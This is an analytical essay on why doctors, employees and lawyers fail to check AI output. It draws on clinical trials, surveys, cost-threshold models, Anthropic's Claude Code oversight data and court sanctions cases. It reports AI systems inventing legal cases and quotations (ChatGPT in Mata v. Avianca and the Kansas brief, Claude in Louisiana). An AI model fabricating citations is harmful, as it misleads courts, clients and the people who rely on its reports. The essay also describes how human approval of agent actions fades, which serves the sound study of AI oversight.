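*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In 140 of these, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 22.6).

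Doctors in both conditions were told not to look anything up, so the study only compared using the assistant with relying on memory. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The assistant also ran during the other 120 consultations, where the doctors could not see it. These consultations show how often doctors reached the assistant's diagnosis on their own. The table gives the share of consultations in which the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion.

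| Assistant's leading suggestion | Doctor could see it | Doctor could not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors who saw the assistant's wrong suggestions made the same mistake 57% of the time, compared with 40% for doctors who could not see them. The doctors who could not see the suggestions presumably made the mistake because the symptoms pointed that way. Without this comparison, readers might have blamed the assistant for all 29 shared mistakes. The difference between the two rates would be the sign of overreliance. After adjustment it is 17.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be due to chance.

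In the raw counts, seeing the assistant's suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by about 18 percentage points when it was right and about 16 when it was wrong. There is no clear sign that the doctors could tell good suggestions from bad ones, and they seem to have benefited mainly because the assistant was right more often than not. Judging from the same counts, when the assistant was wrong, doctors put the right diagnosis first in about 14 of 47 consultations without seeing its suggestion and in about 6 of 51 after seeing it. These numbers are small and unadjusted, but they suggest that wrong advice led some doctors to miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have made.

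Cusacovich and colleagues also report that weaker doctors gained most from the assistant. The quarter with the lowest unassisted accuracy gained 34.8 points, while the quarter with the highest lost 3.0, which could easily be chance. This fits the idea that experts have less to gain, but the method would tend to produce this pattern anyway. The researchers ranked the doctors on the same unassisted consultations they used as the baseline, with only 5 to 13 per doctor. A doctor who happened to get several hard cases would land in the bottom quarter and then appear to improve with the assistant, even if it had no effect. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis.

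### When experts ignore good advice

In a larger study, doctors made their treatment plans considerably worse by leaving out correct advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. Each physician handled two cases with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they chose, in varying order. Specialists had already rated possible actions for each case as helpful or harmful, and software scored the plans against those ratings.

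Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. When they used it, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and 29 of the 101 apparently never wrote to it at all. Wu and colleagues calculate that if physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4.

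That does not make accepting every recommendation a good policy. The scoring rewards complete plans, so physicians may lose points for leaving out counselling or follow-up that they see as someone else's job. Eight LLMs proposed the actions that the specialists rated, which means the scoring may also favour the kind of plan an LLM would write. Because the scores cover whole plans, they don't measure how well physicians rejected GPT-5.4's bad recommendations.

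The study does suggest why generalists might struggle to check an AI system's advice. When Wu and colleagues tested the AI systems alone, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A generalist may recognise a dangerous drug in a plan, but to notice a missing test they need to know that the case calls for it, and they may have asked a specialist because they lacked that knowledge.

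### What a course on AI did not prevent

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations as the model had written them. The other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

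In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026.

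These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, physicians with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed cases. But they may have done worse on the cases without errors if finding one error made them distrust good advice, which would mean the errors themselves did less damage than this figure suggests. On the other hand, NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the averages include people who never saw the errors.

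The physicians probably had enough medical knowledge to catch many of the errors. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle but clinically significant errors that the researchers expected trained doctors to identify. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show how many of the flawed cases these physicians would have diagnosed correctly on their own.

This course was not enough to prevent the harm. The result doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, as Sánchez notes. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, the course halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost only 5, it made physicians more trusting. To find out, researchers would need to give the course to some doctors and not others, give flawed advice to half of each group, and compare how far the two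 groups' scores fell.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* does not show whether training helps physicians benefit from LLMs, because everyone in the trial had been trained. Among the 58 physicians in Pakistan who completed it, those with an LLM scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%. This difference measures the effect of access to the LLM, but the abstract presents it as evidence of a critical need for AI education.

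An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which did not test training, gives little reason to credit the course for the Pakistani physicians' larger gain. According to Sánchez's review, the 50 physicians in Goh's trial scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. The trained Pakistani physicians scored slightly lower with an LLM than Goh's physicians did with GPT-4. Their gain was larger because the Pakistani group without an LLM scored 42.6%, compared with 74% in Goh's trial. The trials used different doctors in different settings, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

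Knowing about AI may also give people little protection if they follow its bad advice for much the same reasons that they follow a colleague's. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

### Whether people can practise checking

A doctor can know that LLMs make mistakes without knowing which sentence to doubt. Practice might help more. A trainee could work through cases with planted errors, then find out which errors they missed and learn where errors tend to occur.

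Everyday use of an AI system gives people poor practice at catching its errors. If the system is right 95% of the time, a user sees an average of one error in every 20 answers, and often nobody tells them when they have missed it. They get far more practice at agreeing with the system. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw ten correct suggestions in a row before they saw a wrong one.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. To show that such an exercise improves checking, researchers would need to compare its students with others who had only the lecture. Sánchez recommends that doctors form their own diagnosis before consulting the system, verify any disagreement and periodically work without AI, but adds that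 no one has evaluated how these habits affect diagnosis. The Lahore researchers have since turned to how doctors use the tool. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests nudges intended to reduce doctors' over-reliance on it.

Working without AI may matter because expertise can fade. In a study that Sánchez reviews, 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall. If AI use caused the fall, experts who are relied on to catch the AI's errors may gradually lose some of the skill they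 need to do so.

### Would other professions do better?

All these trials tested doctors, so their results may not apply to consultants, programmers and lawyers. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, academics missed Gemini's contradiction, which suggests that other experts can make mistakes too, but there were only three academics.

How well the medical results apply elsewhere may depend on how people can check an answer. Sánchez suggests that AI helps radiologists because they can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the stronger results in mammography and the weaker ones in Goh's trial.

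If this is right, the value of expertise will vary within professions as well as between them. A programmer needs almost no expertise to look up a package name in a registry, but may need a great deal to find a security flaw in code that runs. A consultant's market forecast is more like a written diagnosis, because testing it means redoing much of the analysis. A lawyer needs legal training to judge whether a case supports an argument, but anyone with access to a legal database can check whether the case exists. So when a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, a lack of expertise is unlikely to be the reason.

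## Why do people skip checks they know they should make?

A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case could have looked it up, and has probably heard that chatbots invent cases. Most users know about the problem. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among the 187 who used LLMs, 82% knew about hallucinations and 68% said they had come across one. Yet 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 20% trusted the models slightly less and 31% much less.

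Someone who expected errors from the start has no reason to lose trust when one appears, so unchanged trust isn't necessarily a mistake. The detection rate depends on whether people check, and 38% said they always did, 51% selectively and 11% never.

Some of the 38% overstated their care. A few respondents told Ryser and colleagues both that they always verified the output and that they accepted the model's summaries uncritically. Perhaps they did not think of a summary as something to verify.

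The survey also gives some support to the idea that people adjust to the stakes. A quarter of respondents said they checked more when an error would matter more, and 11% said they adjusted their trust in this way. These figures come from open-ended answers, so other respondents may do the same without mentioning it. One respondent was more likely to check if an error would do more damage, if they knew less about the subject or if the answer seemed illogical. Another checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear, which is a poor way to catch plausible errors.

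The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the sample may not represent users in general. The survey itself also caused some of the lost trust, because the questionnaire included an example of a hallucination and at least two people lost trust when they saw it.

### Where the figure of 66% comes from

Ryser and colleagues write that 66% of employees rely on LLM output without verifying its accuracy. They took the number from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) describe the survey in full in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. It covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

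Employees who used AI reported how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work. Of these, 34% answered never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes, often or very often. The 66% who had ever done it include those who did it rarely, so the 42% is a better guide to how many people make a habit of it.

The item's meaning has also shifted as others have repeated it. The original covers AI of any kind, and "evaluating the information" could mean no more than reading it critically. Two 2025 snapshots from the University of Melbourne and KPMG change the wording to "without evaluating its accuracy". *Trust attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* gives 51% for that country, and *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* gives 57%. Ryser and colleagues then use "verifying", which they define as checking against outside sources or one's own knowledge. Someone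 who read a memo sceptically but never opened the contract could truthfully deny the original item without having verified anything.

The survey also asked about good habits, including verifying the accuracy of AI output before using it. Averaged over five such habits, 48% of employees said they practised them most of the time or always. Ryser and colleagues also cite an index by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI content. These figures are all self-reported, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that respondents may understate behaviour that looks bad. None of the surveys measured whether the skipped checks were worth making.

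### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, so people have to decide whether it is worthwhile. Let p be the error rate, L the loss from an undetected error, and c the value of the time a check takes. If a check always finds an error when there is one, it is worth making when p × L is greater than c, which means when the error rate is above c ÷ L.

Suppose checking a memo takes $20 of an employee's time and an error costs the firm $5,000. Checking saves money on average if more than 0.4% of memos are wrong (20 ÷ 5,000). If 2% are wrong, using an unchecked memo costs the firm an average of $100, so a $20 check saves it a net $80.

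Suppose a wrong memo costs the firm $5,000 but the employee only $500, perhaps through a smaller bonus, while the employee feels the full $20 cost of checking because it makes them miss a target or stay late. Checking is then worthwhile for them only if the error rate is above 4% (20 ÷ 500). At an error rate of 2%, a check would save them an average of $10 and cost them $20, so they skip it, and the firm misses out on an average net saving of $80.

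This employee knows the error rate and has reasoned correctly, so a course on hallucinations would not change the decision. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) also identifies incentive structures as a driver of overreliance on AI advice.

A less reliable check is worth making only at a higher error rate. If the check finds only half of the errors, the firm should pay for it only when more than 0.8% of memos are wrong, and the employee will make it only when more than 8% are. People also act on the error rate they expect, which may be too low. The readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues overestimated how often the models were right on exam questions. An employee who had to bear the whole $5,000 would still skip the check if they thought that only 0.3% of memos were wrong.

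### How a better system can lead to more errors

If the employee's threshold stays at 4%, a better AI system can leave the firm worse off. The table shows the cost of 1,000 memos, including the time spent on checks.

| Error rate | Does the employee check? | Errors that get through | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 0 | $20,000 |
| 3% | No | 30 | $150,000 |
| 1% | No | 10 | $50,000 |
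| 0.3% | No | 3 | $15,000 |

In the earlier example, a firm halved its error rate and gained nothing because its reviewers relaxed. In this one, cutting the error rate from 5% to 3% costs the firm $130,000, and the firm is better off only once the rate falls below 0.4%. Real employees would probably cut back on checking gradually, so the jump in cost would be less sudden.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) formalises this argument. A recruiter sees an AI signal about whether a candidate is good and can then find out for certain at a cost C, between 0 and ½. A correct decision is worth 1. The recruiter investigates only if the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C, because outside that range the chance of a mistake is smaller than the cost of avoiding it.

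In this model, the recruiter's accuracy falls and then rises as the AI improves. The recruiter always investigates if the AI is useless and never investigates if it is perfect, and decides correctly in both cases. Between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes trusts a wrong signal. A better signal never makes the recruiter worse off, because the effort they save is worth at least as much to them as the accuracy they lose, but their employer may value accuracy more highly.

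Dell'Acqua ran an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. They had to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, which the researcher knew from test scores. Recruiters were randomly assigned no AI, a weaker AI, a better one or a perfect one, and they knew which type they had. Those with better AI spent less time on each résumé, automatically chose the AI's candidate more often and were less accurate than those with weaker AI. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

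The weaker AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time and the better one 85%. In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, Collins objects that a recruiter with the better AI could have scored 85% by always following it. Anyone who scored lower must have overridden it and been wrong more often than right when they did. On this reading, the recruiters' mistake was to override the AI in the wrong cases, and more effort would have helped only if it had improved their choice of cases. The AI was not an LLM, and its recommendations concerned one measurable skill, so the results may not carry over to checking memos.

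### Why rare errors are easy to miss

A long run of right answers often builds more trust than it should. At an error rate of 2%, there is a 36% chance that 50 memos in a row will be right. After 50 right memos, the true error rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence, which is above even the employee's threshold. Showing that the rate was below the firm's threshold of 0.4% would take about 750 right memos in a row. These figures also assume that someone checked each memo, because an unchecked memo that nobody complains about looks like a success even if it was wrong.

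When errors are rare, most of a reviewer's suspicions turn out to be false alarms. Suppose a reviewer becomes suspicious of 75% of wrong memos and 2% of right ones. If 4% of memos are wrong, about 61% of the suspicions will be justified. If only 0.2% are wrong, about 7% will be. A reviewer who keeps investigating good memos may well stop following up on suspicions.

In one experiment, users of an LLM paid less attention as a session went on. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code for its users, and in manual mode it asks for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers in which researchers replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session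 and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check. It does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at random times. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who clicked through fastest. The testers also worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. Even so, about 83% approved the dangerous command early in the session, so fading attention can't explain most of the failure.

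Paying people to oversee AI consistently becomes much more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose the employer can't see whether anyone checked, and pays a bonus for each memo that turns out to be right. At an error rate of 2%, an employee who never checks still earns the bonus 98% of the time. Checking raises that by 2 percentage points, so if the employee loses nothing else from an error, a $20 check is worth it to them only if the bonus exceeds $1,000 per memo. At an error rate of 0.5%, the bonus must exceed $4,000, although the check now saves the firm an average of only $25.

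A bonus for each error caught would be much cheaper. If 2% of memos contained an error, a $1,000 bonus would cost the firm an average of $20 per memo. But the firm would have to tell real errors from false alarms.

### What records of real use show

Usage records don't rely on people to describe their own habits accurately, but they cover only what happens inside the software. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used its own models to classify 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. It compared the 12.3% of conversations in which Claude produced something such as a document, code or an app with the rest.

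| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced something (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |

Users gave more instructions when they wanted a finished product, but questioned the result less. Anthropic suggests that they may assume polished work is finished. Factual accuracy may also matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page. And users may test the code or show the document to a colleague after leaving the chat, so the chat records may leave out the most useful checks. The records would also count some weak checks, such as asking Claude to explain its reasoning, which does not verify the answer.

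Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the tool act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Someone who approves every action in advance has little need to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the tool run can watch it and step in when something looks wrong. The first pair of numbers alone is therefore not enough to conclude that people become careless. Anthropic interprets the records as a change in how people supervise.

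The records don't show whether the experienced users caught more errors. About 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the tool was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison also covers only people who signed up since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February 2026 averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

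Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the threshold, which predicts fewer interventions when p falls. The figures don't show how many errors the staff missed.

How closely people check also depends on what they are reviewing. In the company's later data, Claude Code users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of proposed plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that people weren't reading them. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it contains an error. But the same users clearly do push back on plans.

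### Time pressure and workload

There is little direct evidence that time pressure makes people skip checks, though it is an obvious explanation. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees who felt more strain at work also reported more complacent use of AI. The correlation was 0.31, so strain statistically accounts for about 10% of the variation in complacent use. The correlation doesn't show which causes which. Strained employees may skip checks to save time, or employees who rely on AI carelessly may make mistakes that add to their strain.

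AI could also give people more time to check. In the same survey, 40% of employees in organisations that used AI said it had reduced their workload, while 26% said it had increased it. The survey did not cover how they used the time they saved. About 48% worried about being left behind if they did not use AI, which may encourage people to adopt it before they know how to check it.

A deadline raises c in the threshold. A reviewer may easily spare twenty minutes for a contract on a quiet afternoon but badly need them for other work just before a meeting. When there is more to check than anyone has time for, checking one item means leaving another unchecked.

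Suppose a reviewer has 50 memos and time to check ten. An error would cost $20,000 in ten of the memos and $2,000 in the other 40, and 2% of each kind are wrong. A check prevents an average loss of $400 on a high-stakes memo and $40 on any other, so if each check costs $20, all 50 are worth making. Checking the ten high-stakes memos prevents an average loss of $4,000, compared with $1,120 for ten memos picked at random, of which an average of two would be high-stakes.

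Either way, the reviewer skips 40 checks that would have been worth making. A manager who calls this carelessness is blaming the reviewer for a staffing decision. The same problem arises when programmers use AI to produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

Software can also create this kind of workload. According to Anthropic, a developer responding to permission requests can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Each decision takes only a moment but interrupts the developer's work, and the great majority turn out not to matter.

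### Is it rational to skip the check?

Checking everything would often take more effort than it saves. Only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic examined across its customers' software appeared to be irreversible. If a user can undo a mistake in seconds, the loss is tiny, and letting the tool run is sensible even if it is wrong fairly often.

The survey by Gillespie and colleagues fits the idea that knowledgeable users choose which checks to skip. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%), and the link remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. But trained employees were also more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time or always (53% compared with 40%). They may check carefully where it matters and skip checks elsewhere, or they may just be overconfident. The 63% also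 includes people who broke company policy and people who had done any of these things only rarely.

People may not save their checks for the work where p × L is highest, as they would if they skipped checks sensibly. In Anthropic's records, humans had some involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. The company also notes that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, so people seem to supervise individual actions less where errors are more likely. This may be reasonable, because a complex task can involve too many steps to approve one at a time, and the user may test the finished product instead.

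Experiments can make people look more careless than they would be with more to lose. Participants in the study by Ding and colleagues looked at the web address behind fewer than 10% of cited answers, although they only had to move the mouse to see it. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command they could have read in seconds. But neither group had much to lose. When L is close to zero, the threshold predicts that people will skip even a check that takes very little effort, so these experiments can't show that people would be as careless with their own money or data. To find out, researchers would need to give participants a real share of the loss and vary its size.

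A decision can be rational for the employee but bad for the firm. In the memo example, the employee gains $10 on average by skipping each check, while the firm loses $80. With 2% of memos wrong, the employee would start checking if an undetected error cost them more than $1,000, or if a check took less than $10 worth of their time.

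## How did invented citations get past lawyers and courts?

Law has the best records of AI errors that people failed to catch. Most court filings are public, and each citation refers to a specific decision, so anyone can check whether the decision exists and contains the quoted words. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check, because a fake case discredits the side that cited it. Once a judge learns of a fake citation, the lawyers may have to explain under oath who wrote the brief and who checked it.

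In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned these decisions, the lawyers filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

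### What the count of cases includes

That summary comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who began collecting such cases in April 2025. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, gives the June total as 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the US, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain.

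Lawyers are involved in a minority of the US cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes a LawDistrict analysis in which 60% of the cases involved people representing themselves, who usually have no colleague to review what they file. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, cited Charlotin's count of 239 US cases involving lawyers as of 18 February.

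Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. This leaves out fakes that lawyers caught before filing, that nobody noticed, or that the parties dealt with without a ruling. The database therefore can't supply the error rate or the detection rate in the harm formula. It also covers the US better than other countries because US court records are easier to get. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) lists more British cases than Charlotin's database had in June, but Lee's count is from September and includes suspected fakes, so the difference doesn't show how many cases Charlotin missed.

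The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases. The software vendor Vaquill AI (2026) recorded his total as 2,184 on 10 October, and he added 150 over the next six weeks. Only 117 cases in the November total dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older.

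The errors may also be getting harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law. In LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, 53% were invented cases, 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed, and 20% were false quotations. Checking only that each case existed would miss nearly half of these errors.

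Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but a list of the fake citations that courts noticed doesn't show how common they are. The court records are more useful for showing how particular checks failed.

### Five signatures in Kansas

The fullest account comes from a patent case in Kansas. In June 2025 the retailer Overstock asked the court to exclude testimony from an expert for Lexos Media IP, because he had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". One of Lexos's lawyers, who had practised for over thirty years, drafted the response.

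Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026) contains the prompts and sworn statement of the lawyer who used ChatGPT. He first described the problem to ChatGPT and asked it to "fashion an argument that the report should not be struck". He put some of the resulting cases and quotations into his draft and sent it to colleagues, intending to check them later. For the second draft, he told ChatGPT to write, as a judge, an order denying Overstock's motion with supporting case law, because he thought this would produce the most relevant cases. Both times, he requested authority for a conclusion he had already chosen, without asking whether any existed.

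He did not check the second batch either. He said he either thought he had already checked it or was too distracted because his mother and aunt were dying. Nobody can verify what he meant to do, and a lawyer facing sanctions has reason to present himself sympathetically, but the prompts he disclosed hardly help his case.

Five lawyers, including the drafter, signed the brief. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2026) describes what each of them did.

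| Lawyer | Role in the brief | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Added ChatGPT's citations and did not check them | $5,000 fine; lost permission to appear in the case |
| Lead lawyer | Never read it | $3,000 fine |
| Senior colleague | Never read it; was on holiday abroad when it was filed | $3,000 fine |
| Associate | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections | None beyond a finding that he broke the rule |
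| Local lawyer | Read it on the day it was due, but checked no citations | $1,000 fine |

The last fine follows from the total of $12,000 for four lawyers in Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*

The local lawyer's mistake is perhaps the most instructive. He had noticed an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, found the case and corrected the citation. He told the court that this time none of the quotations or citations drew his attention. He was looking for citations that seemed wrong, so he missed the plausible ones that ChatGPT had invented.

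The lead lawyer's firm banned its staff from using AI. The associate says he obeyed the ban, but it didn't apply to the drafter, who worked for another firm. The first firm's lawyers argued that they had no reason to suspect the drafter of using AI. The judge replied that anyone who signs a brief must make a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on and cannot delegate that duty.

Looking up the case names would not have exposed most of the errors. Of the eleven problems the court lists, one involves a case that doesn't exist, one is a wrong citation for a real case, and nine involve real cases that don't contain the quotation or don't support the argument. In *Liquid Dynamics*, a real case, the appeals court had upheld the exclusion of an expert's testimony that relied on an incorrect definition. The brief cited it for nearly the opposite, with an invented quotation, and a reviewer had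 to read the case to discover this.

### What reviewers thought they were reviewing

The lawyers in the Kansas case agreed on who was responsible for the brief, but those in an Illinois case against the Chicago Housing Authority seem to have disagreed about what a review included. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that, at a defence firm of about 440 lawyers, a partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to write text for a post-trial brief.

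The partner told the court that she knew AI could hallucinate, but not that it could invent case law. She also knew that other partners, including lead counsel, would review her draft, and they did. Lead counsel told the court that he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. She could therefore expect a review to catch her errors, and he could believe he had completed one, although neither had checked the cases.

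The other side noticed that an important case cited in a brief did not exist. The firm that filed the brief apologised and said that an "exhaustive investigation" had traced the problem to one lawyer. Lead counsel pointed out that the fake was only one of 58 cases in the brief. The other side then found 14 places where a cited case did not support the claim, including invented quotations and holdings (the legal conclusions of a case). It also found hallucinations in two earlier filings.

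Even after the firm knew that ChatGPT had invented a case, it did not disclose the other errors. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and one lawyer $10,000. The court considered the most serious part to be what the lawyers did after they had had time to find and admit the errors.

The lawyers filed the invented citations despite having been warned about unverified AI output. Their firm required them to review AI output meticulously, and several of them, including the drafter, had published articles about the dangers of using it without verification. Another court had sanctioned the drafter for a filing with at least 12 invalid citations. Despite the firm's policy, apparently nobody opened the cases before filing.

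### How much three reviews are worth

Suppose three people review a brief, and each catches 70% of the fake citations. If they all check independently, 2.7% of the fakes get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If two of them don't check because they assume the third has, 30% get through, about eleven times as many.

| What the three reviewers do | Fakes that get through |
|---|---|
| Each checks independently and catches 70% | 2.7% |
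| Each catches 95% of the half that look odd and 45% of the half that look right | 8.3% |
| Each makes less effort and catches 33% | 30% |
| Two assume that the third has checked | 30% |
| Each assumes that another has checked | 100% |

In the second row, each reviewer still catches 70% of the fakes on average, and none of them is making less effort. But the fakes that fool one reviewer tend to fool the others, so three times as many get through as in the first row. The Kansas case suggests that this happens in practice, because the local lawyer caught an incomplete citation but missed the fakes that looked complete. If all three reviewers caught exactly the same 70%, the second and third would catch nothing that the first had missed.

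The bottom rows show what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less because others share the task. Some of this reduction in effort is reasonable. In the earlier memo example, a check saves money if more than 0.4% of the documents are wrong. If two earlier reviewers each caught 70% of the errors that reached them, only 9% remain for the third, whose check saves money only if more than 4.4% of the documents were wrong to begin with. A third reviewer who skips the check may be deciding sensibly, but on the false belief that the first two did theirs.

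The court records are consistent with diffusion of responsibility but don't prove that it caused the missed checks. The lawyers gave their explanations afterwards, when it might have helped them to claim that they had relied on someone else. The lead lawyer in Kansas might not have read the brief even if he had known that nobody else would check it. The records also cover only reviews that failed, so they don't show how often having several reviewers works.

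Checking a few citations can expose a brief that contains many fakes. If 14 of 60 cited cases don't exist, looking up five at random gives a 75% chance of finding at least one fake, and looking up ten gives a 95% chance. A reviewer who finds one then has good reason to check the rest. A single fake among 58 cases is much harder to find, because ten random checks have only a 17% chance of including it.

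### When AI checks the AI

In a Louisiana injury case, a law clerk noticed some fabricated quotations in the first draft of a motion to exclude evidence. According to The Straits Times, the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude, which had written the draft, to correct them, then filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal work.

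The clerk's discovery gave the lawyer reason to distrust the whole draft, but he treated it as a list of errors to fix. His request for corrected quotations may also have encouraged more inventions, because it assumed that the court had written something suitable. If it had not, the right correction was to delete the sentence or change the argument.

In the trademark case *Flycatcher*, a solo lawyer in New York filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. In *Opinion and Order*, issued in February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts his testimony that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He said he ran some arguments through the research tool vLex, used Paxton AI to check the citations, and then ran the brief "through AI to check again". He admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself.

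He suggested that the AI review had introduced the errors. The judge did not believe this, partly because his explanations contradicted one another, and concluded that he had generated fake citations with AI and failed to verify them. The brief contained 14 fake citations after the three rounds he described, but his testimony is the only evidence that those rounds took place, so the case does not reliably show how well AI review works.

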